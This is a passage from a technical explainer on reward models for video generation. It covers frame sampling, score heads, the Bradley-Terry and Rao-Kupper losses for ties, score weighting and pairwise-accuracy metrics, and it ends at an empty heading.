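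Constructed pairs cost less than human labels, but developers still have to pay to generate the clips. The researchers generated about 193,000 clips for the 164,000 pairs in the training and validation data, not counting the shuffled and stuttering copies, which cost almost nothing to make. At the earlier list price of $0.75 per clip, that is about $0.88 per pair. Human labels would cost about $1.25 each if developers reused clips as much as VideoReward did, or $2.76 with two new clips for every pair. Constructed pairs are also quicker to replace, since developers can apply the same interventions to a new generator without recruiting anyone.

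### Preferences nobody can construct

Developers can use an intervention to label a pair of clips only if they know which clip is better before anyone watches them. Nearly everyone prefers a clip that shows events in the right order over a shuffled one, but developers know of no edit that is sure to make a clip funnier or its colours more appealing. Some viewers like fast cuts and others like long, quiet shots. A developer could easily make one clip of each kind, but would still have to ask people which is better.

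Changes confined to one quality also can't show how people weigh one quality against another, such as blurry detail against stuttering. The researchers used the same number of pairs for each of the eight interventions, which may not match how often each fault occurs or how much people mind it.

The anchor is also labeled the better clip in every pair, so the pairs show many ways a clip can be worse than the anchor but no way it can be better. If the anchor's generator tends to make people walk stiffly, and the worse clips show the same stiffness, the labels contain no information about that fault.

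An AI judge can answer questions of taste, but it may be less reliable on them. In *Loupe*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of people on 90% of pairs for visual correctness and 80% for aesthetics. This may be partly because people disagree more about taste than about errors such as a missing hand, and a three-to-two majority is harder to predict than a unanimous vote.

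## How the reward model reads text and video

A reward model gives each output a score. It can process every word of the prompt and a text answer, but developers usually give it only a small selection of frames from a video. A fault that appears only in the omitted frames cannot affect the score.

### From an answer to a score

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. The model is a stack of layers, often around 30, and each layer recalculates every hidden state using the tokens that came before. By the last layer, the hidden state of "bank" depends on whether the earlier words were about rivers or money. Because later tokens can't affect the hidden states of earlier ones, only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and answer.

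Where an ordinary language model would use this hidden state to predict the next token, a text reward model has a score layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wn × hn

If the hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.5, 1, 2), the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Real hidden states usually have a thousand numbers or more, but the score layer is still tiny compared with the rest of the model, which does nearly all the computation. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating any text.

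### From a clip to a score

A vision-language model adds a vision encoder, a network that converts pictures into tokens the language model can process. To score a clip, developers select some frames, and the language model processes the tokens from those frames together with the prompt. The score layer works as it does for text.

Liu and colleagues' VideoReward samples two frames per second, so it receives 10 frames from a five-second clip. In Wu and colleagues' work on PRISM, the generator Wan2.1 produces 81 frames for a clip of that length, at 832 by 480 pixels. VideoReward would receive about one in eight of those frames, each shrunk to about half as many pixels, or roughly 6% of the clip's pixels. Because the sampled frames are half a second apart, a hand that loses a finger for a third of a second may look normal in all of them.

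Liu and colleagues noticed during training that more frames and a higher resolution generally made VideoReward more accurate. Sampling frames at a fixed interval also worked better than sampling a fixed number per clip, especially for judging motion in clips of different lengths. At two frames per second, frames are always half a second apart. With eight frames per clip, they would be 0.375 seconds apart in a three-second clip and 0.75 seconds apart in a six-second one, so a person walking at the same pace would move twice as far between frames in the longer clip.

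### When more frames help

Li and colleagues tested nine reward models and two general vision-language models with different numbers of frames per clip, from 4 up to 48 where the model allowed it. The models had to tell original clips from copies that stuttered or had their segments in the wrong order. Going from four frames to each model's maximum raised average accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for stuttering but only 1.5 points for segment order.

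Models varied widely around the averages. On stuttering, VideoReward gained 24.6 points and reached 82.3% at its best frame count, while GPT-4.1 gained 18.9. VideoReward was an exception on shuffled order, where it rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 66%, compared with 100% for people. GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points on the same task.

A stuttering copy has 8 to 12 different pictures, so four frames from it will usually all differ, as they would in the original. With 32 frames, each picture appears about three or four times in a row, so comparing neighbouring frames is enough to detect the fault. A wrong order can be harder to detect because doing so may require comparing frames that are far apart, as when a shattered glass is later whole again.

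Reward models that score each frame separately cannot use the order of the frames, and one of them, PickScore, got 45% of the shuffled pairs right. Models that process the frames together could use the order, but most did little better. Their training data seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of frames. The two models that Li and colleagues trained on constructed pairs got 84.9% and 89.5% of the shuffled pairs right, even for new prompts. These two may only be detecting the jumps between segments, but even that requires comparing frames.

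### Where the scores come from in VideoReward

The usual design would compute all three of VideoReward's scores from the final token, which comes after both the video and the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the same video can then get a different visual quality score when its prompt changes, a problem they call context leakage.

They prevent this by arranging the input so that the prompt comes late:

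1. The frames come first.
2. Instructions for judging visual quality follow, with a special token at the end that holds the visual quality score.
3. Next are the instructions for judging motion quality, with a token for that score.
4. The instructions for text alignment come after that, followed by the user's prompt.
5. The token for text alignment comes last.

The same score layer converts the hidden state of each special token into a number. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens, and the visual quality and motion tokens come before the prompt, so changing the prompt cannot change their scores. The text alignment token comes after everything else, so it can use both the frames and the prompt.

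Using separate tokens instead of a single final token raised accuracy on motion quality from 72.4% to 74.7%, lowered it on visual quality from 76.3% to 75.7%, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. But both clips in each test pair shared a prompt, so the test provides little evidence about whether scores stay consistent across prompts. With separate tokens, a prompt that mentions cooking, for example, can't raise VideoReward's visual quality score for a clip, but food shown in the clip still could.

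Under this arrangement, the visual quality score cannot take the user's request into account, so it may be unfairly low when the user asks for grainy footage in the style of a 1920s newsreel. The motion quality score may also be unfairly low for a video of a sleeping cat, because the instructions call for a low score when a clip has little movement.

### Reading several layers

A score layer normally uses only the output of the model's last layer. Lian and colleagues suspected that this loses information, because earlier layers may contain more about small visual faults and later ones more about the meaning of the scene. Their reward model, SoliReward, therefore combines the outputs of several layers.

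The model starts with a query, a learned list of numbers that determines how much each token counts. At the first chosen layer, it compares the query with every token's hidden state and computes a weighted average in which the best matches count most. This average becomes the query for the next chosen layer, and so on up the stack, so signs of a deformed wrist in an early layer can affect which tokens count most in a later one. In a 28-layer model, for example, the chosen layers were 7, 14, 21 and 28. A second query gathers information from the last layer alone. The model adds the two results, and the score layer turns the sum into a score.

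The researchers compared this method with three simpler ones: using the final token, using a special token (as VideoReward does), and using the model's probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question as the score. The table shows the share of pairs each method got right on clips from generators outside the training data.

| How the model produces its score | Physics and deformity | Match with the prompt |
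|---|---|---|
| Final token | 78.7% | 31.9% |
| Probability of "yes" | 78.5% | 31.4% |
| Special token | 73.6% | 58.4% |
| Several layers | 80.1% | 60.3% |

The two results near 32% are worse than guessing because the scores had collapsed onto a few values, so many clips got identical scores and could not be ranked. Avoiding this collapse seems to be the main advantage of SoliReward's method. When the scores did not collapse, the gain was smaller and depended on the choice of layers. With Qwen2-VL-2B, which VideoReward also uses, the probability of "yes" gave 77.1% on physics and deformity, while five layers gave 78.9% and six gave only 75.7%.

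SoliReward scores one dimension at a time, so a developer who wants to assess both physics and text match has to run two models. Increasing model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on clips from new generators by four to five points, but increasing it further to 14 billion added less than two.

### Written judgements

Some reward models output a single score without reasons, and they use the same learned weights whether the clip shows a boxing match or a sunset. Some newer ones write out what they are judging before they score the clip.

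*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnifiedReward-Flex, which takes a prompt and two clips and writes a comparison. It always covers the match with the prompt, visual quality and camera work, and chooses specific points to check under each. It can also add a dimension, as it did with action and physics for a clip full of movement and physical contact. It names a winner on each dimension and then an overall winner.

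The researchers first trained the model to imitate comparisons written by a stronger AI model. They then had it write two comparisons of the same clips and used DPO to favour the one whose verdict matched people's. If both matched, another AI model chose the one with better reasoning and people checked its choice. The researchers discarded pairs in which neither matched.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, UnifiedReward-Flex was good at telling a stronger generator from a weaker one but poor at judging motion. Given two clips made from the same prompt, it chose the stronger generator's clip 88% or 82% of the time, depending on the weaker generator, compared with 78% and 65% for VideoReward. But when the worse clip had unnatural motion between otherwise unchanged frames, UnifiedReward-Flex was right only 54% of the time, compared with 85% for VideoReward. The models also differ in size and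 training data, so the written reasoning may not have caused these differences.

The model in *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first writes a rubric for one quality, such as lighting, consisting of several weighted themes and tips for scoring. It writes the rubric from the prompt alone, so it cannot make the rubric more lenient for a poor clip. It then scores the clip from 1 to 5 on each theme and computes a weighted average.

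To get finer scores, the researchers multiply each digit from 1 to 5 by the probability the model assigns to it, then add the results. If the model gives 3 a probability of 10%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 30%, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. When the researchers asked a general model with 7 billion parameters to write down a score, it gave both clips the same score in 182 of 240 pairs. Using the probabilities left only one tie.

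Adding a rubric nearly doubled the spread of the scores, but accuracy on the pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. With only 240 pairs, that drop could be chance, but there is no evidence that a rubric alone improved the judgements. Rubrics were more useful in training. A model trained with rubrics on just 480 pairs gave scores that had an average correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same pairs without rubrics.

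Text researchers use rubrics too. Tang and colleagues cite two text projects from 2026. *OpenRubrics* generates rubrics for reward models on a large scale, and *Rubric-ARM* uses reinforcement learning to train a rubric-based reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. If a rubric for medical advice includes whether the answer mentions when to see a doctor, the reward model can check the full answer. To judge whether a dancer in a video moves smoothly, the model in the 240-pair test would have to rely on only two frames per second.

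### Scoring an unfinished video

Reward models built on vision-language models work best on finished clips. Partway through denoising, a clip is only a noisy, compressed representation. Developers can convert it to pixels, but the result looks very different from the videos the reward model was trained on.

Wu and colleagues therefore built PRISM on top of a video generator, which must already interpret noisy clips to generate video. They pass the noisy clip and the prompt through the generator's first 12 layers. A learned query extracts the relevant information from the output, much as in SoliReward, and a small network turns it into a score. They train only these added parts, which have 21.8 million parameters, and leave the generator unchanged. They add the same amount of noise to both clips in each training pair, with amounts ranging from almost none to almost pure noise.

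On VideoGen-RewardBench, the set of newer clips that Liu and colleagues labelled, PRISM ordered 70% of pairs correctly when about 90% of each clip was noise, compared with 52% for VideoReward. The comparison favours PRISM because VideoReward was applied directly to the noisy pixels. The generator could have estimated the finished clip first, which would have given VideoReward a clearer video to score but required more computation.

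Training the whole generator as well, instead of leaving it unchanged, raised accuracy on the researchers' own test set from 77.9% to 78.4% but lowered it on VideoGen-RewardBench from 72.9% to 63.2%.

Scoring clips before they are finished can save a lot of computing. Suppose a developer wants the best of five clips, and each takes 50 denoising steps. Finishing all five takes 250 steps. Choosing after step 10 and finishing only the winner takes 5 × 10 + 40 = 90 steps, or 36% as many. With the generator CogVideoX-2B, choosing early with PRISM raised the average score on VBench, an automatic benchmark, by 0.89 points. Finishing all five and choosing with VideoReward raised it by 0.82. Choosing at random also appeared to add 0.28, so the 0.07-point difference between the two methods means little, but PRISM got a similar result with far fewer steps.

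Choosing a clip after a single step cut the whole process to 10% of the time needed to finish all five clips and score them with VideoScore2, a much larger reward model, but the gain of 0.25 points was no better than that from a random choice. PRISM works only on clips in the compressed format of the generator it is built on, so developers can use it partway through generation only if they have access to that format.

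### Using prediction errors as a score

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, do without a score layer altogether. They train a generator on human preferences with DPO and keep a copy of the original. To score a clip, they add a known amount of noise to it and have both versions predict the direction from the clean clip to the noise. The correct answer is known, so they can measure how far off each prediction is:

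score = β × (original generator's error − trained generator's error)

Here β is a positive constant. If the original's error is 0.50 and the trained version's is 0.46, the difference is 0.04, which suggests that the clip resembles the ones people preferred. If the trained version's error is 0.53 instead, the difference is −0.03. The researchers can repeat this at several noise levels and average the results.

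The method follows from the theory behind DPO, in which a clip's reward depends on how much more probable the trained generator makes it than the original generator did. The reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out when comparing two clips with the same prompt. Exact probabilities are impractical to compute for video, so the researchers approximate them using the prediction error.

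GenRM-Flow got 86.8% of pairs right with a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and 89.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The pairs were judged only on motion quality, and the researchers had removed ties and labels with low agreement. They chose the 4,800 test pairs at random from 84,597 pairs made with 48,757 clips. Each clip appears in about 3.5 pairs on average, so most clips in the test pairs probably also appeared in training pairs. The other reward models in the comparison had the same advantage, but a generator trained directly on the clips may benefit more from the overlap. PRISM's drop on outside data after full training is another reason to test GenRM-Flow on clips from other sources.

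Unlike PRISM, GenRM-Flow needs the finished clip because it adds the noise afterwards. The clip can stay in compressed form rather than being converted to pixels, but used this way, GenRM-Flow cannot help stop the generation of a bad clip early.

### The cost of scoring eight clips

Training a generator with GRPO requires scoring several clips per prompt, and Lian and colleagues used eight. The table shows how much work this scoring takes with each reward model and how often each model agrees with the correct or human label. The tests differ between rows, so the last column gives VideoReward's accuracy on each row's test.

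| Reward model | Parameters | Work for eight clips | Test | Accuracy | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 2.3 billion | 8 passes | VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.6% | – |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 9 billion | 28 written comparisons | IsoVRBench | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| RewardVerse | 7 billion | 1 rubric per quality, then 8 scorings | VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | 66.0% | 75.6% |
| PRISM | 0.6 billion | 8 passes through 12 blocks | VideoGen-RewardBench, finished clips | 72.9% | 72.4% |
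| GenRM-Flow | 1.3 billion | 16 passes per noise level | Its own motion pairs | 86.8% | 78.3% |

UnifiedReward-Flex needs by far the most computation, because eight clips form 28 pairs and the model generates each comparison token by token. RewardVerse can reuse a rubric for every clip with the same prompt. RewardVerse is much less accurate than VideoReward, but it was trained on less than 1% as many pairs. The VideoReward figure in the last row is for a version that Fu and colleagues rebuilt on a larger, 8-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on their own pairs.

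## Fitting scores to wins, losses and ties

Before training, a reward model gives arbitrary scores. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss function, a formula whose value is larger the worse the scores fit the annotators' choices. The basic formula is the same for text and video. Video researchers have extended it to handle ties and separate scores for each dimension, while several recent extensions for text deal with how strongly people prefer one answer.

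### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so developers can calculate how probable people's choices are under the current scores. Suppose people made three choices, and the model gives those choices probabilities of 73%, 88% and 50%. If the choices are independent, the probability of all three is 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.50, or about 32%. Maximum likelihood means looking for the scores that make this product as large as possible.

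With 100,000 pairs, the product would be too small for a computer to store. Developers therefore take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. Each pair then adds this amount to the total:

loss = −log P(winner over loser) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the logarithm is natural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to score differences.

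To reduce the loss, developers need its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the gap grows:

gradient = −(1 − P(winner over loser))

Suppose the winner scores 0.5 points more than the loser. The model gives the observed choice a probability of 62%, so the loss is 0.47. The gradient with respect to the gap is −0.38, so widening the gap lowers the loss. If a training step moves each score by a tenth of the gradient, the winner gains 0.038 points and the loser drops by the same amount. The gap grows to 0.576 and the loss falls to 0.45.

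A training step changes the scores indirectly, by changing the model's weights. The gradient of the loss for a weight is −(1 − P) times the difference between the weight's effect on the winner's score and its effect on the loser's, where P is the model's predicted probability that the winner is preferred. If increasing a weight raises both scores equally, for example because both clips show a beach, the gradient from that pair is zero and the weight stays the same.

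Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little influence. At a gap of 2, the size of the gradient is only 0.12. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in way of concentrating on hard examples. The gradient is larger when the model has a pair the wrong way round, reaching 0.88 at a gap of 2. This is useful if the model is wrong, but the gradient is just as large if the label is wrong, so a careless click on an obvious pair has a large effect. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which studies reward models for text, also lists sensitivity to noisy data among the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry approach.

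The loss does not depend on the medium. Liu and colleagues minimise the same expression for videos that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives for text answers. The limitations listed in the guide also apply to both. The model cannot represent ties or cyclic preferences, it gives an output the same score whatever the alternative was, and it combines every aspect of quality into one number.

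### Strong and weak preferences

The basic loss treats narrow and large wins alike. Some text projects ask annotators how much better the winner is, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reviews how developers have used the answers. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss. In one version, the margin was 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much better the winner was.

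Multiplying the loss gives a strong preference more weight, while subtracting a margin also requires a wider gap between the scores. Suppose the winner is significantly better and already leads by 3 points. The ordinary gradient has a size of 0.05. Multiplying the loss by 3 raises it to 0.14, while subtracting a margin of 3 from the lead raises it to 0.50, the same as if the scores were equal.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that developers pick the numbers by hand and that neither formula comes from a theory of how people choose between "better" and "slightly better". The numbers do look somewhat arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a version that multiplies the loss by 1 if the two answers have the same quality level, by 3 if they have neighbouring levels, and by 10 if one is good and the other bad.

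*Beyond Binary Preferences* instead proposes ordinal regression, which divides the range of possible gaps between two scores into zones, one for each grade of preference, and learns the boundaries from the data. VideoReward's annotators didn't grade how strongly they preferred one video, but they could call a tie, which can be treated as a middle zone between the two wins.

### Discarding ties or forcing a choice

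The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them. This wastes labels that cost as much as any others and removes the only direct evidence that two clips deserve similar scores. Without that evidence, the reward model can learn to score such clips far apart. When Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward without ties, it often gave tied clips quite different scores.

Developers can also forbid ties, so that annotators who can't decide have to guess. If they guessed at random, their labels for equally good clips would, on average, pull the clips' scores together. But most pairs have only one label, so the model is trained on a definite winner and may learn some accidental difference between the clips. And if undecided annotators tend to choose the cleaner, more static clip, forcing a choice adds to the motion bias.

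### The Rao-Kupper model

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. Their version has an extra number, θ (theta), which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + θ × exp(rB))

P(B wins) = exp(rB) / (exp(rB) + θ × exp(rA))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. Raising θ makes A less likely to win, because the formula multiplies B's strength by θ. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to shifting the Bradley-Terry curve by log θ.

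*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied the model to text and suggested that datasets with ties labelled by people would improve the results. Liu and colleagues, who cite that work, had such labels for video. They chose θ = 5 by experiment, which shifts the curve by 1.6 points.

| Score gap in A's favour | A wins, Bradley-Terry | A wins, θ = 5 | Tie, θ = 5 | B wins, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
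| 0 | 50% | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

A tie is the likeliest outcome until the gap reaches about 1.5 points.

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. For a tie, its gradient is P(A wins) − P(B wins), which pulls the scores together whenever one clip is ahead. When A leads by 2, a tie label pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. A label saying that A won pushes them apart with a strength of 0.40, compared with 0.12 under plain Bradley-Terry. The model therefore learns to give tied clips similar scores and clear winners a larger lead.

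θ determines the predicted probability that people will call two equally good clips a tie, which is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) at a gap of 0. If people call such clips a tie 90% of the time, θ should be 19. Liu and colleagues used 5 for all three dimensions, although people may find it easier to separate clips on one dimension than on another. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same model to rank video generators, estimated θ from the annotations along with the generators' scores.

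Roger Davidson proposed an alternative to Rao and Kupper's formula in 1970. It keeps the odds of A winning rather than B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If equal scores again give a tie 67% of the time, a gap of 2 in A's favor gives A a 38% chance of winning and B a 5% chance, with a 56% chance of a tie. The gap has to be wider than under Rao and Kupper's formula before a tie becomes unlikely.

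### What modelling ties changed in VideoReward

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of VideoReward to compare the losses. One learned to predict annotators' ratings from 1 to 5 by minimising the squared error, one used Bradley-Terry, and one used Rao-Kupper. The table shows their accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench. When ties count, the test treats any score gap below a cut-off as a predicted tie, and uses the cut-off that gives each model its best result.

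| Dimension and test | Ratings | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, ties left out | 73.6% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Visual quality, ties counted | 54.2% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Motion quality, ties left out | 65.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Motion quality, ties counted | 61.2% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Text alignment, ties left out | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Text alignment, ties counted | 52.6% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
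| Overall, ties left out | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| Overall, ties counted | 58.4% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

Pairwise training helped most with motion. With ties excluded, it raised accuracy by 8 points for motion, 3.5 for visual quality and less than 1 for text alignment.

However, plain Bradley-Terry was worse than ratings at recognising ties on visual quality and motion. Its 59.4% accuracy on motion is barely above the 59.1% that random scores reach. Random scores do best with a cut-off that calls every pair a tie, so about 59% of the motion labels must be ties. The model had learned to order clips well but not to recognise when two clips were equally good.

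Modelling ties mostly solved this problem. It raised accuracy by 8 points on visual quality and 5 on motion when ties were counted, and lowered it by about 1 point on each when they weren't. Accuracy on the overall score hardly changed. That score averages the three dimension scores, so false gaps on different dimensions may partly cancel out, which would leave less for the new loss to correct. Modelling ties therefore helps developers who need the separate scores more than those who use only the average.

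Cheng and colleagues made the same comparison when training the reward model for *Reward Lightning*, also with θ = 5. When accuracy included tied pairs, modelling ties raised it from 71.9% to 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 56.4% to 59.9% on GenAI-Bench, whose clips are mostly older. Both tests used overall labels, so the small gain on VideoGen-RewardBench matches the result for VideoReward.

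### Limiting the effect of easy pairs

Another change to the loss mattered much more to Cheng and colleagues. About a quarter of their 64,390 training pairs didn't need a person to choose the winner. In 12,000 pairs, a real video beat a generated one, and in 5,000, a normally generated clip beat one made in only one to four denoising steps. The gradient for such a pair shrinks as the score gap widens but never reaches zero, so the model can keep lowering its loss by exploiting superficial signs that a video is generated. Those signs don't help it choose between two clips from the same generator.

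The researchers kept a running average of the score gaps in hard pairs and used it as a ceiling for easy ones. If hard pairs have an average gap of 0.8, an easy pair with a gap of 1.5 no longer affects training. Without the ceiling, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench with ties counted fell from 72% to 62%. The ceiling would probably help less on a dataset with fewer obvious pairs.

The ceiling has nearly the opposite effect to Llama 2's margin, which requires larger score gaps for clearer wins. That margin reflects how much better a person thought the winner was, whereas a real video may win easily for reasons that have little to do with the faults developers want to correct.

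### SoliReward's treatment of ties

The annotators who worked for Lian and colleagues passed or failed clips one at a time, and the researchers made pairs from the results. A pass and a fail use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Two passes count as a tie, with this loss:

loss = −½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A)

This is the loss for two annotators who disagree, one choosing A and the other B. It is lowest when the scores are equal. When the scores differ by 2, the gradient pulling them together has a magnitude of 0.38, which never exceeds 0.5 however wide the gap.

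Without these ties, training compares passing clips only with failing ones. One passing clip could score 3 and another 9, as long as both scored higher than the failing clips. The extra 6 points might come from something irrelevant, such as a plain background, and a generator trained on the scores would then learn to produce plain backgrounds. Adding the ties brought the scores of passing clips closer together at the high end.

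Lian and colleagues reject VideoReward's approach for their own data because it would also treat two failed clips as a tie, even if one showed a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face.

The objection holds for clips that annotators judged separately, but not for VideoReward's own labels, because those annotators saw both clips and could say that the one with the bent finger was better. If they called two bad clips a tie, they had found them about equally bad, so discarding that label would lose information.

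On the researchers' own data, accuracy was 77.6% with plain Bradley-Terry, 77.8% with Rao-Kupper and 78.3% with their own loss, though the losses differed more in their effect on a trained generator. The Rao-Kupper version also included 150,000 extra pairs in which both outputs failed, so the test changed both the formula and the data. Rao-Kupper might have done as well or better if only pairs in which both outputs passed had counted as ties, but the researchers don't report that combination.

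Rao-Kupper seems the better choice when annotators compare clips side by side, because it gives a tie its own probability and can use every label. When annotators pass or fail each clip separately, SoliReward's loss is safer, provided that the passing clips are about equally good.

With pass-or-fail labels, developers could also train the model to classify each clip instead of comparing pairs. Lian and colleagues got 76.0% accuracy this way, compared with 78.5% for their pairwise loss in the same test. Combining the two gave 78.3%, but the average gap between winners and losers fell from 3.7 points to 3.0. A classifier is trained only to separate passing clips from failing ones, so its training does less to rank the clips within each group.

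### Combining several scores into one

VideoReward gives each clip three scores, but choosing a winner or training a generator usually requires a single score. Liu and colleagues normalise the three scores to a common scale and take their unweighted average. Normalising matters because the gap between two clips' Bradley-Terry scores reflects how predictable people's choices are. If annotators nearly always agree on text alignment but often split on motion, the text alignment scores will be more spread out and would dominate an average of the raw scores.

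The weights can decide which clip wins. Suppose clip A looks beautiful but barely moves, while clip B moves more but looks less polished. In the last column, motion quality and text alignment have twice the weight of visual quality.

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Equal weights | Motion and text doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
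| Clip B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Clip A wins with equal weights, and clip B wins with the others. Both sets of weights come from real projects. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weights on motion and text alignment because these vary more than visual quality when the same generator starts from different noise. Greater variation doesn't show that viewers care about those dimensions twice as much.

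Cheng and colleagues applied their weights to the annotators' ratings before training, so the reward model learned a single combined score. Changing the weights would require computing new labels and retraining the model. Developers who train separate scores can choose the weights afterwards, and Liu and colleagues let users set them during video generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends separate scores for text too, for example for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

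Developers can learn weights from people's overall choices instead of setting them by hand. VisionReward scores a clip from the answers to 64 yes-or-no questions and uses the Bradley-Terry loss only to fit the weight of each answer. Lian and colleagues object that this method produces a limited set of possible scores and can't rank clips finely. Learned weights can also pass on motion bias.

Any weighted sum lets a strength make up for a weakness. A gorgeous clip of a cat could beat a plain clip of a dog even when the prompt asked for a dog. To prevent this, a developer could set a minimum score for text alignment and compare only the clips that reach it.

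### Predicting a distribution of scores

A single score also hides disagreement between viewers. If four people rate one clip 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both clips average 3. A reward model could instead predict a distribution, such as a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5 for the second clip. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose such a model for video in *Aligning Human Sense*.

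The researchers used Video-Bench, which contains 8,799 generated clips that four annotators each rated on nine dimensions. They first separated the clips on which the annotators agreed, where all four ratings matched or only one differed, by no more than a point. By this standard, 29% of the ratings for action and 43% of those for motion were unreliable. They then trained a scoring model on the reliable clips and replaced the other labels with its predictions.

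They then trained the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each clip. The loss adds the usual squared error to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If the model puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4 when the target is 3, all the probability has to move by one point, so the simplest form of the distance is 1.

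But the target for each clip is a single corrected label, not the spread of the four ratings. The distance is zero only when the model puts all its probability on that label, so the loss penalises any spread in the prediction. For the clip rated 1, 1, 5 and 5, the researchers would already have replaced the ratings with one predicted score. The model therefore can't learn from these targets which clips divide viewers, even though it predicts a distribution of scores. Learning that would require keeping the individual ratings as the target, and probably collecting more than four per clip.

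Adding the Wasserstein term raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the dimension and whether ties counted. The test had only 100 pairs, so each gain amounts to a few pairs at most and could easily be due to chance.

Zhai and colleagues also found that pairwise training degraded more than training on ratings as the labels became noisier, which seems to contradict VideoReward's results. But Video-Bench contains ratings rather than comparisons, so they presumably derived their pairs from the ratings, and an error in either rating can reverse the winner. VideoReward's annotators compared the clips directly, so rating errors could not affect its pairs.

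## Testing a reward model

Developers test a reward model on held-out pairs, which people have labelled but the model has not seen in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and even an ideal model would score below 100% on most sets of human labels because annotators disagree. Accuracy also depends heavily on how developers count ties and which outputs they pair.

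### Two kinds of tie

A reward model may give both clips in a pair the same score. Suppose people have picked a winner in each of ten pairs. Model A never ties and orders seven pairs correctly. Model B uses a coarse scale and ties on four pairs, but orders five of the other six correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Tied | Ties count as errors | Ties left out | Ties count as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
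| Model A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 83% | 70% |

Model A wins under the first rule, model B wins under the second, and they draw under the third. A guess would score half a point on average. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which tests models on images and text, gives half a point for exact ties.

The same reversal happened on IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark of constructed pairs. VisionReward averaged 58.0% and ranked seventh of nine reward models when ties counted as errors, but averaged 71.3% and ranked second when ties were left out. PickScore's accuracy stayed at 69.7%, but its rank fell from second to fifth.

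VisionReward tied on 21% of the pairs, giving both clips the same score. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores and rarely tied. LiFT, an older video reward model, produced ten different scores, gave one of them to 40% of the clips, and tied on 61% of the pairs.

Leaving out ties can overstate how well a model does if it ties on most pairs. When Tang and colleagues had the general vision-language model write down its scores, it tied on 182 of 240 pairs and got 93% of the other 58 right. That is 54 correct pairs out of 240, or 22.5%. When its scores were calculated from the probabilities of the digits instead, it got about 190 pairs right, but its accuracy without ties fell to 79.5% because that figure now included the close pairs.

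Li and colleagues count it as an error when a reward model gives two clips equal scores, because people can see the difference between the clips. This is the more useful rule for a developer who needs to pick the better clip, since a tie doesn't help with that.

People also rate some pairs as ties. Developers can leave these pairs out, or include them and call a tie whenever a model's two scores are close enough, using the cut-off that gives each model its highest accuracy. Liu and colleagues included ties this way when they compared ways of training VideoReward. On motion quality, VideoScore, LiFT and VisionReward all got 59%, the same as random scores, while VideoReward got 66%. Choosing the cut-off on the test labels makes every model look slightly better than it would with a cut-off fixed in advance.

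### Tests for text reward models

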